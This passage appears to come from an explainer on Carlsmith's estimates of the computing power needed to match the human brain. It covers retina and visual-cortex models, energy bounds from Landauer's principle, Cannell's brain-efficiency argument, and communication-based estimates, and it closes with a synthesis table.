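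He calculated that the primate network takes about 10^5 FLOPs for each 0.83-millisecond step, or 10^8 FLOP/s. Here he assumed that the whole network serves a single cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina. The tenfold difference between the two estimates therefore comes from his assumptions about how many cells share a network. The whole salamander network needs more than 100 times as much computing power as the primate one.

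Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues later showed in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023) that the salamander network does much more than find edges and movement. They trained it only on natural scenes, then tested it with the artificial patterns that neuroscientists use to study the retina. The network shifted its response ahead of a steadily moving bar, reacted when the bar reversed, and responded to a missing flash in a regular series. These are among the functions that Moravec left out. The researchers also varied the number of filters in the first two layers and kept eight in each, the smallest number that gave nearly the best predictions. The network therefore doesn't have needlessly many filters in those layers, although the test did not cover filter size or clip length.

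The network's input is a 400-millisecond clip, so it cannot reproduce the retina's slower effects. By early 2020, Baccus's laboratory had not checked whether the network captures correlations between cells, and had barely tested it in dim light or when the light changes suddenly. Baccus thought a complete model would need something like one simple unit per cell in the retina, or fewer, and would not have to simulate dendrites or ion channels.

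### From the retina to the whole brain

Even the retina's size is uncertain. Moravec put its weight at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams, which makes the brain roughly 4,000 to 100,000 times heavier. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, depending on whether the retina's light-sensitive cells are included. To compare synapses, Carlsmith used a figure of about a billion for the retina, which he took from Sarpeshkar without knowing Sarpeshkar's source.

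| Basis for scaling | Factor | From 10^9 (edges and movement) | From 10^13 (salamander network) | From 10^14 (primate network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | 4×10^12 to 10^14 | 4×10^16 to 10^18 | 4×10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
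| Energy use | 4×10^3 | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 | 4×10^17 |

The results range from 10^12 to 10^20 operations per second. Differences in the scaling factor account for three of these eight orders of magnitude, and differences in the estimated computing power needed to do what the retina does account for the other five.

Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg preferred to count neurons because he thought the tissues were too different to compare by volume. Baccus thought volume might work, but he answered only "maybe" when asked whether neurons in the cortex take about as much computing power to model as those in the retina. A cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs. If the computation grows with the number of connections, it is better to scale by synapses, which gives the highest estimates.

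The cortex also has far more feedback between its regions. Baccus said this might make the timing of spikes matter to the millisecond, in which case his network's 10-millisecond steps would be too coarse. And the retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain. But Moravec argued that vision is so important that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue.

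### Why the retina estimates disagree

Moravec's estimate for the retina and the one from the primate network differ by a factor of 100,000, partly because they are for different tasks. Moravec estimated the computation needed to detect edges and motion. A network that predicts spikes has to reproduce how particular cells in a particular animal respond, including any quirks that the rest of the brain ignores, but it may also capture useful functions that nobody has identified.

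A model of the retina, like a model of a single neuron, can score high on accuracy and still fail in an important way. Baccus gives the example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes, though its output may correlate almost perfectly with the retina's.

The networks may also do more arithmetic than their task requires. Carlsmith pointed out that an image classifier can run on about as much computing power as the salamander network while handling some 60 times as many input values, and that it also identifies objects. But the comparison is uneven, because the classifier processes ten still images per second, while the retinal network processes a 40-frame video clip 100 times per second, for a total of 4,000 frames.

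The salamander network has already processed most of those frames. Its first layer reprocesses the whole clip at every step and accounts for 95% of the operations. A network with a running memory might avoid much of this repetition, as the ELM neuron later did for a single cortical cell. The primate network has such a memory, and it uses less than 1% as much computation as the salamander network for an image patch more than a third as large.

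Carlsmith considered the two networks' estimates of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his mechanistic range. He did not know what either network would look like at the scale of a whole retina, and researchers had hardly begun to look for the smallest network that could do the job. Moravec's figure also made him doubtful, because Pearlmutter expected it to be accurate for robot vision and Carlsmith found it surprising that the functions Moravec omitted would raise the computing power required by four or five orders of magnitude. Still, the networks trained to predict neurons, including the one that Beniaguev and colleagues built for a cortical cell, all took a lot of computing power, which he thought might be a sign of complexity that simpler models miss.

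### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

For the visual cortex, Carlsmith used networks that sort pictures into categories such as breeds of dog. These networks predicted the brain's activity better than earlier models did, although nobody designed them to copy it.

Yamins and colleagues (2014) showed pictures to monkeys and to a network trained to categorise objects, then used the activity in the network's layers to predict how the monkeys' neurons fired. They predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing, and 51.7% in V4, an earlier stage. Explainable variance is the part of the variation in a neuron's response that repeats when the animal sees the same picture again. Cadena and colleagues (2019) got a similar result in V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex. Features from a classifier explained 51.6% of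 the explainable variance, slightly more than the 49.8% explained by a three-layer network trained on the neural recordings.

Other evidence supports the resemblance between image classifiers and the visual cortex. Units in a classifier's early layers respond to edges at particular angles, much as neurons in V1 do, and later units respond to curves, as some neurons in V4 do. Bashivan and colleagues (2019) used a network to design images that made chosen V4 neurons in monkeys fire more than they naturally would.

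Explainable variation is only a small part of the total, though. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons and kept only the 166 in which the picture accounted for at least 15% of the variation in firing. In those neurons it accounted for about 28% on average. Classifiers explained half of that, in about half of the recorded neurons, so they explain only about 7% of all the variation in V1. Kording was unimpressed by such percentages for another reason. He said a single trivial fact about a computer could account for half the variance in its transistors' activity.

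### The estimate from EfficientNet-B2

EfficientNet-B2 is an image classifier designed to use little computation, about 10^9 FLOPs per image. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, its top five labels include the right one about 95% of the time, which is roughly human level. People can recognise about ten images per second, and at that rate the network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s.

To get from there to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess how far the network falls short of human vision and how much of the brain does the same job:

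whole-brain FLOP/s = 10^10 × shortfall ÷ share of the brain

V1 has roughly 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons, and the visual cortex as a whole has perhaps 1% to 10%. Carlsmith assumed only a small part of this capacity goes to anything like classifying images.

| Case | Capacity used for classifying | Share of the brain | Shortfall | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
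| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 |

The tenfold shortfall reflects the eye's finer resolution. The optic nerve carries signals from about a million ganglion cells, while a typical classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers. The factor of 100 is roughly the extra computation needed for BiT-L, a larger classifier that performs better on unfamiliar pictures. Carlsmith admitted that he had made up the last factor of ten.

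The overall range is nearly the same as the one Carlsmith got from counting synapses, but this is poor confirmation, since he called the inputs "very made-up". He took the
 result only as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low, because getting well above 10^17 FLOP/s would require assuming that even 1% of V1 does more than 1,000 times as much as EfficientNet-B2.

The choice of task can change the result by more than that margin. EfficientDet-D7, which locates and labels several objects in one image, uses 3×10^11 FLOPs per image, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Using it in the middle case gives 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s, which is above the mechanistic range.

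### What the visual cortex does besides labelling

The share of the brain that classifies images is uncertain because nobody has found a piece of cortex that does only that. Kate Storrs, a vision researcher whom Carlsmith interviewed, said that naming the main object in a picture is a tiny part of what the visual system can do. The system also has to represent a three-dimensional space that a person can move around in. Marblestone wasn't sure that object detection is the right description of what the visual cortex does.

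Experiments on mice show that activity in V1 reflects more than what the animal sees. Stringer and colleagues (2018) found that an animal's own movements predict activity there, and that the same neurons represent both the movements and the pictures. Saleem and colleagues (2017) had mice run along a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places, and found that the response in V1 depended on where the mouse thought it was. Neurons in the visual cortex also learn over time, while a classifier's weights normally stay fixed after training.

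Carlsmith compared estimating how much of the visual cortex's work classifiers do to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question may have no sensible answer, so even "at least a millionth" may be unjustified. If the same is true of classifiers and the visual cortex, assuming a very small share does not give a safe lower limit.

He was also unsure that the classifiers of 2020 had reached human level even at recognising objects. Such networks' performance fell by 40 to 45 percentage points when Barbu and colleagues (2019) tested them on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove the usual clues from background and viewpoint. Another network, BiT-L, recovered about 25 of those points. Small changes to an image that a person might not notice could also make a network misclassify a school bus as an ostrich. And people can probably tell apart more than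 10,000 kinds of object, and individual ones such as a favourite mug. However, the networks scored more than five percentage points higher than people when both saw ordinary images for only a fifth of a second.

One objection to the whole method is that the brain may use far more resources on a task than a computer would. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head occupies a great many neurons, but it takes a computer one FLOP. Carlsmith thought vision was less open to this objection, because natural selection strongly favored brains that were good at spotting food and predators, but not brains that were good at arithmetic.

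### Better classifiers are no longer better models of the brain

Around 2014, networks that classified images more accurately also predicted neurons' responses more accurately, so it was reasonable to think that engineering and evolution were leading to the same solution. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that the relationship was already weaker among the best classifiers, and it no longer holds.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that networks matched IT neurons better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, where they explained about half the variance. Above that, more accurate networks matched the neurons less well. They also tested hundreds of networks from a public library, of which 111 performed at human level on a corrected version of ImageNet and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched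 IT no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

This is probably because the newer networks use different clues from people. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object, and compared these with the parts that influence a network's decision. The most accurate networks often relied on backgrounds, textures or watermarks. Training a network to use the same parts as people improved its match to IT, so the decline is not inevitable.

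Gokce and Schrimpf ran a more controlled test in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024). They trained more than 600 networks themselves, including EfficientNet-B2, varying network size and the number of training images. As training compute increased, the networks' match to neurons levelled off at about 0.48 out of 1. EfficientNet, the family that Carlsmith used, still does comparatively well. In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025), three EfficientNet models scored 0.17 to 0.19 for their match to human visual cortex, while DINOv3, a much newer network with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.12.

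*Applicability of scaling laws to vision encoding models* (2023) reports that larger models did predict brain activity more accurately within one family, EVA-02-CLIP, especially in higher visual areas. There was no such clear trend across all the models in the study.

These findings weaken the estimate of how much of the brain a classifier replaces, because classifiers' resemblance to the cortex was the main reason to think that classifying images is a noticeable part of the cortex's work. They also make it less likely that classifiers miss half of the explainable variance simply because they are too small. If size were the problem, larger networks should have recovered some of it. But Linsley and colleagues found that among the more accurate networks, the number of parameters did not explain which ones matched the neurons best.

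The functional method, however, requires only that a machine do the brain's task, not that it work like the brain. Gokce and Schrimpf also measured how closely the networks' mistakes in recognising objects resembled those of primates, and this match kept improving with scale. According to their fitted curve, halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much training compute. Under their rule for dividing that compute, most of it should go into more training images, and the network would grow only about 30-fold. The compute needed to process one image would rise by roughly the same factor, which lies between the 10-fold and 100-fold shortfalls in Carlsmith's low and middle cases.

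## Bounds from energy and estimates from communication

The mechanistic and functional methods both depend on a judgement about what some part of the brain is doing. Carlsmith's other two methods start from quantities that are easier to measure. One derives an upper limit on the required computing power from the brain's energy use, and the other derives an estimate from the communication between neurons.

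Some physical limits are too high to be useful. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5×10^50 operations per second, but its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Carlsmith used a much lower limit, based on the energy needed to erase information.

### Landauer's principle

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

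The principle follows from the second law of thermodynamics, by which total entropy never falls. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. A memory cell that might hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The surroundings must gain possible states to compensate, which generally requires them to gain energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist, illustrated this with a gas. Its molecules all lie on the floor when they have no energy, but adding energy lets them bounce around in many more arrangements.

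A computer that erases a bit therefore has to release heat, and the temperature determines how much. Physicists define temperature as the energy it takes to add a unit of entropy, so the physicist Jess Riedel regarded the principle as little more than a restatement of that definition. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) also covers which temperature to use. The brain can absorb some entropy itself, but not indefinitely, so it has to pass it on through the blood and skull, which are at about 310 kelvins even on a cold day:

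1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3×10^-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ 3×10^-21 joules ≈ 7×10^21 erasures per second

Twenty watts is at the high end of published estimates of the brain's power use, which mostly run from 10 to 20. By one loose estimate, about 40% of the brain's energy goes to housekeeping such as making proteins. Using 10 watts and excluding housekeeping would lower the limit to 2×10^21.

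Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, got a limit of 1.6×10^22 by dividing the same 20 watts by 1.3×10^-21 joules. That figure is less than half the correct energy per erasure at body temperature. It equals kT times the base-10 logarithm of 2, so Sandberg probably used that logarithm instead of the natural one. With the natural logarithm, his calculation also gives 7×10^21.

Sharna Jamadar and colleagues concluded that the brain uses only 5% more energy on demanding tasks than at rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). Counting only that extra watt would give a limit of about 3×10^20 erasures per second for a single task. But a task may also depend on activity that continues at rest, so the full 20 watts is the safer figure.

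Even the simple division is approximate. Landauer's formula applies to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, in contact with surroundings at one temperature, but the brain keeps receiving new inputs, performs many computations at once and contains bits that are correlated with one another. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, said that making the calculation rigorous would be a large research project. He accepted the simple version as a first pass, good enough for a popular science magazine but not for a physics journal.

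### From erasures to FLOP/s

Converting erasures to FLOP/s would be easy if the brain did ordinary computer arithmetic. Suppose a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81. Many pairs of numbers add up to 81, so the computer has lost information. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit number erases at least 8 bits, which limits a 20-watt computer at body temperature to 9×10^20 such operations per second. Real circuits also discard intermediate results. In the most efficient digital multiplier in one comparison, an 8-bit multiplication erases 512 bits, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 operations per second.

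However, the brain may work quite differently, and a process can need a lot of arithmetic without erasing anything. The philosopher of physics David Wallace gave Carlsmith the example of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to a given product. This can take an enormous number of FLOPs, but it doesn't have to erase anything, because each product has only one such pair and so the answer contains all the information in the question.

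Carlsmith extended his bridge analogy to explain the problem. If every brick needs a pound of mortar, the amount of mortar in the old bridge limits how many bricks it can contain. But if the old bridge is steel, the amount of mortar in it doesn't show how many bricks a replacement would need to do the same job.

To get from 7×10^21 erasures to 7×10^21 FLOP/s, he also had to assume that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation. Kaplan and Riedel expected both to be true. Riedel added the condition that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead, and said he would be fairly shocked if it could not.

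Carlsmith's "algorithmic arguments" for the first claim appeal to the nature of information processing. Riedel pointed out that the brain has to reduce a vast input to a simple answer. For example, trillions of photons may reach the eye from a rock flying towards someone's head, and the brain has to turn them into a decision to dodge left or right. The programs people write also constantly discard information. Kaplan expected about one erasure per operation in any computing system, because a computer rarely does many complicated things with a bit before erasing it.

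Riedel's example shows that the brain discards much of its input, but not how much computation it does first. A system that erases a trillion bits could still perform a thousand operations for each one. Carlsmith found the algorithmic arguments plausible but not decisive, partly because computer scientists know how to compute with almost no erasures.

### Reversible computing

An operation is logically reversible if its output determines its input. Adding 23 and 58 becomes reversible if the computer keeps the 58 along with the sum, 81, because subtracting 58 from 81 recovers 23. Any computation can be broken down into reversible steps. These extra numbers pile up, but the computer can copy its final answer and then run the program backwards, which removes the saved numbers without irreversible erasure.

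Avoiding erasures takes surprisingly little extra computation. Riedel cited a method that Charles Bennett published in 1989, which makes a program two or three times slower at worst. In theory, a machine could do a huge amount of arithmetic with almost no erasures, so Landauer's principle would not usefully limit how much it could do.

Wolpert disagreed. He said that reusing the machine requires erasing the old input and all the intermediate results it stored, which cancels the savings. Running the program backwards seems to answer the objection about intermediate results, but the old input and the answer still have to be erased. Riedel thought this mattered little, since most interesting computations use far more memory for intermediate results than for inputs and answers.

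Christiano thought the loophole was serious enough that the energy cost of erasure cannot by itself limit the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), he imagined proteins that directly multiply large matrices, the main operation in deep learning. Under Landauer's principle, these multiplications would only have to be reversible, and reversible ones are just as useful for deep learning. If evolution had access to such proteins, brains might have relied on them from the start. Kaplan did not think such matrix multiplications were a helpful example of what the brain could be doing.

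A reversible program, which preserves every bit, can still run on hardware that wastes heat for other reasons. To do many FLOPs' worth of work while dissipating less than kT ln 2, the brain would need both reversible computation and physical parts that waste almost no energy.

### How much energy the brain uses per operation

Christiano considered reversible parts extremely unlikely because they are so hard to build. An ordinary computer can spend energy to force each part into a known state before the next step. A reversible computer can't do this, so its design has to work for whatever state each part is in. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, said that the closest existing examples were rudimentary systems such as simple oscillators. The V100 graphics processor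 uses about 3×10^-12 joules per FLOP, a billion times the energy needed to erase one bit.

Measurements of neurons also suggest that they are far from the limit. Lennie's estimate of 2.4×10^9 ATP molecules per spike, at about 25 kT each, comes to 6×10^10 kT, enough for roughly 9×10^10 erasures. Divided among the 1,000 to 10,000 synapses the spike reaches, that is 9 million to 90 million erasures per synapse. The mechanistic method allows at most 100 FLOPs for sending the signal across a synapse and another 100 for learning. If those figures are about right, the energy bound is at least tens of thousands of times too high.

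Other evidence also suggests that the nervous system uses far more energy than the minimum needed to process information. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 kT for each bit they "observe", though Carlsmith was unsure what "observe" meant here. Riedel noted that the nerves that carry a signal to kick a leg use far more energy than they need to specify how far to move the muscle.

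Kaplan gave general reasons to expect this waste of energy. The brain is warm and its parts are large, so its signals must be strong enough to stand out from noise, and producing them takes energy the brain cannot recover. The brain also relies on diffusion, which always increases entropy. Frank contrasted this with the superconducting circuits some engineers use for reversible computing, where a signal can travel under its own momentum with very little loss.

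Some biological processes are much more efficient. A study Wolpert worked on found that ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, come within about two orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit. He expected neurons to be much less efficient but said he did not know. Since biology can get near the limit when it assembles molecules one by one, the evidence from spikes does not rule out efficient computation elsewhere in the cell.

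Christiano was willing to bet that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. Twenty watts can supply about 2×10^20 of these molecules per second, so this would lower the limit to 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Each limit below depends on what one assumes the brain needs to do the equivalent of one FLOP.

| Assumed minimum for one FLOP | Cost in erasures | Most FLOP/s on 20 watts |
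|---|---|---|
| One erasure | 1 | 7×10^21 |
| Loss of 8 bits | 8 | 9×10^20 |
| One ATP molecule | 36 | 2×10^20 |
| Ten ATP molecules | 360 | 2×10^19 |
| 8-bit digital multiplication | 512 | 10^19 |

Frank was the most cautious of the physicists. He thought the brain might contain nearly reversible processes that play some part in cognition, such as chemical reactions close to equilibrium or the gradual changes involved in learning. These could use less than kT of energy per operation, so the calculation would miss them. He knew of no evidence for or against this, but he expected any such effects to be subtle and slow, and to add little to the computation needed for a simulation. He leaned weakly towards thinking that a digital model of cognition could leave them out.

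Carlsmith considered it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s, and thought that even 10^20 was probably more than enough. He found the hardware arguments more persuasive than the algorithmic ones, but noted that the hardware arguments hardly use Landauer's principle. They directly compare the energy of a biological operation with the usefulness of a FLOP, so kT ln 2 has no special role. The limit of 7×10^21 therefore depends on expert judgement about neurons as well as on physics.

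Kaplan said that using Landauer's principle to set an upper limit on the brain's computation was like using the world's population to set an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He thought the true figure was many orders of magnitude lower, but he found the limit useful against people who say nobody has any idea how much the brain computes, or who think matching it requires a very detailed biophysical simulation. Simulating every neuron in such detail might take 10^24 FLOP/s, more than 100 times the highest limit in the table. If the two bridging claims are right, nearly all of that arithmetic would reproduce the physics of the cell and would not be needed for the brain's tasks. The figure of 2×10^21 FLOP/s for the seven-layer networks of Beniaguev and colleagues is below the highest limit but above the other four.

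Kaplan also doubted that neurons do a lot of hidden internal computation. Neurons are fairly similar across species, so animals with very few of them would presumably have this ability too, and it would be hard to explain when and why the ability evolved.

### Cannell's argument that the brain is close to the limit

Kaplan and Wolpert took the large gap between Landauer's limit and the brain's likely computation as a sign that the brain is inefficient. Jacob Cannell argued that reliable computing makes most of the gap unavoidable. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, he estimated that the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 multiply-and-add operations per second, and that any conventional computer would need nearly as much energy as the brain to do the same.

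Cannell's first point was that a switch using only kT ln 2 of energy, about 0.02 electronvolts, is useless because heat flips it so often that its output is close to random. The error rate falls to about 1% at 0.1 electronvolts, and he put the energy needed for high reliability at about 1 electronvolt.

Cannell also treated a synapse as an analogue multiplier, which represents a number by the amount of charge that flows. Charge comes in separate particles that move partly at random, so a more precise result requires more of them. For 8-bit precision, he estimated 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each, or 10,000 electronvolts per multiplication. At 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second, that comes to roughly 0.1 to 1 watt.

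Wiring adds a similar amount. Cannell modelled a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each using up to 1 electronvolt to pass on a bit. Sending 10 bits per second along all the brain's axons and dendrites would then take about 1 watt. He put the brain's actual power use at about 10 watts, so on these estimates it uses only around ten times the minimum.

If this is right, it sets a much tighter upper limit on computation than Landauer's principle does. At 10,000 electronvolts each, 20 watts can power only about 10^16 multiplications per second. But that limit assumes the brain computes mainly by 8-bit analogue multiplication at its synapses. Cannell counts operations by multiplying the number of synapses by firing rate, as in the mechanistic method, so the count does not independently confirm Carlsmith's figure.

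Cannell was mainly interested in what happens after AI matches the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had said the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, which would leave a lot of room for better hardware. Cannell thought conventional hardware had little room left to improve, so he expected AI to improve more gradually.

The analysis attracted little discussion at first, and *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* offered a reward for a technical review. Among the later posts, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is the most direct reply and disputes all three parts of the energy estimate.

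On reliability, the reply distinguishes the energy that holds a bit in place from the energy lost in erasing it. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine could in principle recover most of that energy and lose only kT ln 2. Cannell answered that every conventional computer loses all of it, and that the papers he cited assumed this. Both points can be true, since Cannell's is about existing machines rather than what physics allows.

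On precision, the reply points out that nothing in physics requires analogue arithmetic. A digital 8-bit multiplication that erases only its two inputs needs less than 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell objected that this ignores how a working multiplier is built and wired. The efficient design that Carlsmith cited makes 512 erasures, which raises the minimum to about 10 electronvolts, still only a thousandth of Cannell's analogue estimate. If each erasure takes 1 electronvolt to meet Cannell's demand for reliable switches, the total is about 500 electronvolts, or a twentieth of that estimate. This total leaves out the wires inside the multiplier.

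The objection about wiring is more damaging because it can be checked against existing technology. There is no minimum energy needed to move a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell accepted that light and superconductors can carry signals with little loss but considered them impractical for the short connections in a chip. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, one reader pointed out that ordinary copper network cable carries 10 billion bits per second over 100 metres using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is less than a tenth of the energy per bit per nanometre that Cannell had given for reliable signals. Cannell conceded to another commenter that a segment of wire can be longer than a nanometre, but thought this would require a higher voltage.

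In response to the criticism, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". With that qualification, his claim is about what engineers can build with familiar technology, and a new kind of component could overturn it.

Other commenters doubted that energy efficiency matters much for AI. One compared brains to birds, which fly efficiently, and AI to aeroplanes, which burn more fuel but get from New York to London faster. Cannell himself estimated that a brain-sized AI could run on about 1 kilowatt per copy, roughly 100 times the brain's power, and said human workers cost far more than the energy they consume. Sandberg had argued in 2016 that an AI designed from scratch might use compressed representations instead of billions of neural firings, so that its energy needs would have little to do with the brain's.

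### Counting messages between neurons

In *Brain limits*, Merkle (1989) suggested basing a measure of the brain's power on signal propagation, because sending signals between components was becoming a major constraint on computers. The communication method develops this idea by relating an amount of communication to the amount of computation that usually goes with it.

One measure of communication is traversed edges per second, or TEPS, which comes from a supercomputer test called Graph 500. In the test, a computer searches a large random network of points joined by links, or edges. It starts at one point, visits all its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it has covered the network. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. The test requires little arithmetic, but the computer must fetch a lot of information from distant parts of memory.

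AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats neurons as the points and synapses as the links, so a spike that crosses a synapse counts as following one link. With 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain scores:

1.8×10^14 × 0.1 = 0.18×10^14 TEPS

3.2×10^14 × 2 = 6.4×10^14 TEPS

The fastest supercomputer on the test at the time scored 0.23×10^14, just inside this range.

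AI Impacts then looked at eight leading supercomputers and found a mean of 1.7×10^9 TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 590 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, its computing power would be between 1.1×10^16 and 3.8×10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave this range as 10^16 to 3×10^17.

AI Impacts presented its measure as relatively independent of earlier estimates of the brain's computation, but it starts from the same count of spikes through synapses as the mechanistic method. It then multiplies that count by about 590 FLOPs per spike, a ratio based on the design of supercomputers, while the mechanistic method uses 1 to 100. The result can therefore be no more reliable than that ratio, and any error in the synapse count or firing rate affects both methods in the same way.

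### Whether the supercomputer ratio applies to brains

The eight machines had similar ratios, with a median of 1.9×10^9 and a mean of 1.7×10^9 TEPS per 10^12 FLOP/s. This shows that engineers building supercomputers at about the same time made similar choices. For the ratio to apply to the brain, the brain would need a similar balance between communication and arithmetic, even though it is made of different materials and evolved for different purposes.

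One reason to doubt this is that supercomputers may have far more arithmetic capacity than they can use on tasks like Graph 500. AI Impacts quotes John Gustafson of Intel as saying that floating point arithmetic had become so fast that it was almost irrelevant to predicting performance across the full range of applications. If much of a machine's arithmetic capacity goes unused while the machine waits for data, 590 FLOP/s per TEPS is more than the communication requires, and the estimate for the brain is too high.

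Following a link would also have to be about as demanding as sending a spike through a synapse. A spike could carry more information than a link in the test if its exact timing matters, and the method ignores communication within neurons. The test's networks have up to 2×10^12 points with an average of 32 links each, while the brain has 10^11 neurons with several thousand connections each. AI Impacts expected this difference to matter little, because search time depends mainly on the total number of links. It also thought a random network should be harder to search than the brain's, where more connections may be local.

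A clear advantage of the communication method is that the information content of spikes, which carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, is easier to estimate than the number of operations a neuron performs. AI Impacts estimated that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes to communication. Brains would be unlikely to have evolved to use so much energy this way if more communication were not valuable.

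### Christiano's comparison with a graphics processor

Christiano measured the brain's communication in bits. If neurons fire about once a second and the timing of a spike matters to the millisecond, each spike can arrive at any of 1,000 moments, so specifying its timing takes log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. The result depends only weakly on the assumed precision, because timing to the microsecond would just double it to about 20 bits.

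At about 10 bits per second each, 10^11 neurons send about 10^12 bits, or 10^11 bytes, per second. Christiano used this figure as his bound for short-distance communication, in which each neuron can reach about 10 million others nearby. About 10^8 axons connect the brain's two hemispheres, and he put communication across the whole brain at no more than 10^9 bytes per second.

A V100 moves about 10^12 bytes per second between its processor and memory, and 3×10^11 to and from other chips. This is about 10 times as much data as the brain moves over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. Christiano argued that if we know only that two computers are comparable in one respect, our best guess is that they are comparable in other respects too. By this reasoning, the brain's computing power is probably similar to the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s, or lower.

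He had another reason to expect communication and computation to be roughly in balance. Both use energy and space, and extra computation is worth less and less if communication stays the same. A brain that did the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s with so little communication would be poorly designed, since evolution could have improved it by shifting resources from computation to communication. And if biology had found a way to compute with extremely little energy and space, a machine with less computation might still match the brain's overall performance by communicating more.

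Christiano's figure is at least 100 times lower than the one AI Impacts got from supercomputers, partly because the two methods count communication differently. The TEPS method counts a spike that reaches 5,000 synapses as 5,000 links, while Christiano counts it as one 10-bit message. The two estimates also compare the brain with different machines. Christiano pointed out that traditional processors do less computation per unit of communication than graphics processors, and that using the ratio for traditional processors would give a very low estimate of the brain's computing power.

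The V100 also differs from the brain in other respects, as Carlsmith noted. It uses 300 watts, while the brain uses 20. If computing power were proportional to energy use, the brain would have about 7×10^12 FLOP/s. Comparing memory gives a much higher figure. At one byte per synapse, the brain stores 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, while a V100 stores about 3×10^10. Matching the brain's memory would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, with a combined 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s. The estimates from energy use and memory thus differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

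Carlsmith did not vet the communication estimates and included them mainly to encourage others to investigate. He suggested measuring how much information the brain can send over different distances, and checking whether the trade-offs engineers face between communication and computation also apply to biology. The best balance between the two may vary by task, and it has changed over time in computers.

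## How the methods were combined into a figure near 10^15

The four methods gave results from 10^12 to more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith combined them by judgment, without assigning numerical weights or averaging the results, and described his conclusions as a "subjective synthesis" of the evidence. The table lists the main estimates from the review's conclusion and how seriously he took each one.

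| Estimate | FLOP/s | Weight in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic, very low: groups of neurons instead of single cells | below 10^13 | Plausible, even for a fairly brain-like model |
| Mechanistic, low: about 1 FLOP per spike through synapse, simple neurons | 10^13 to 10^15 | Plausible; the usual default, but far from proven |
| Mechanistic, high: about 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse, more complex neurons | 10^15 to 10^17 | Plausible, especially if learning takes a lot of computation |
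| Mechanistic, very high: detailed biophysics or demanding learning rules | above 10^17 | Possible, but little strong evidence for it |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 10^21 | Interesting, but little weight on its own |
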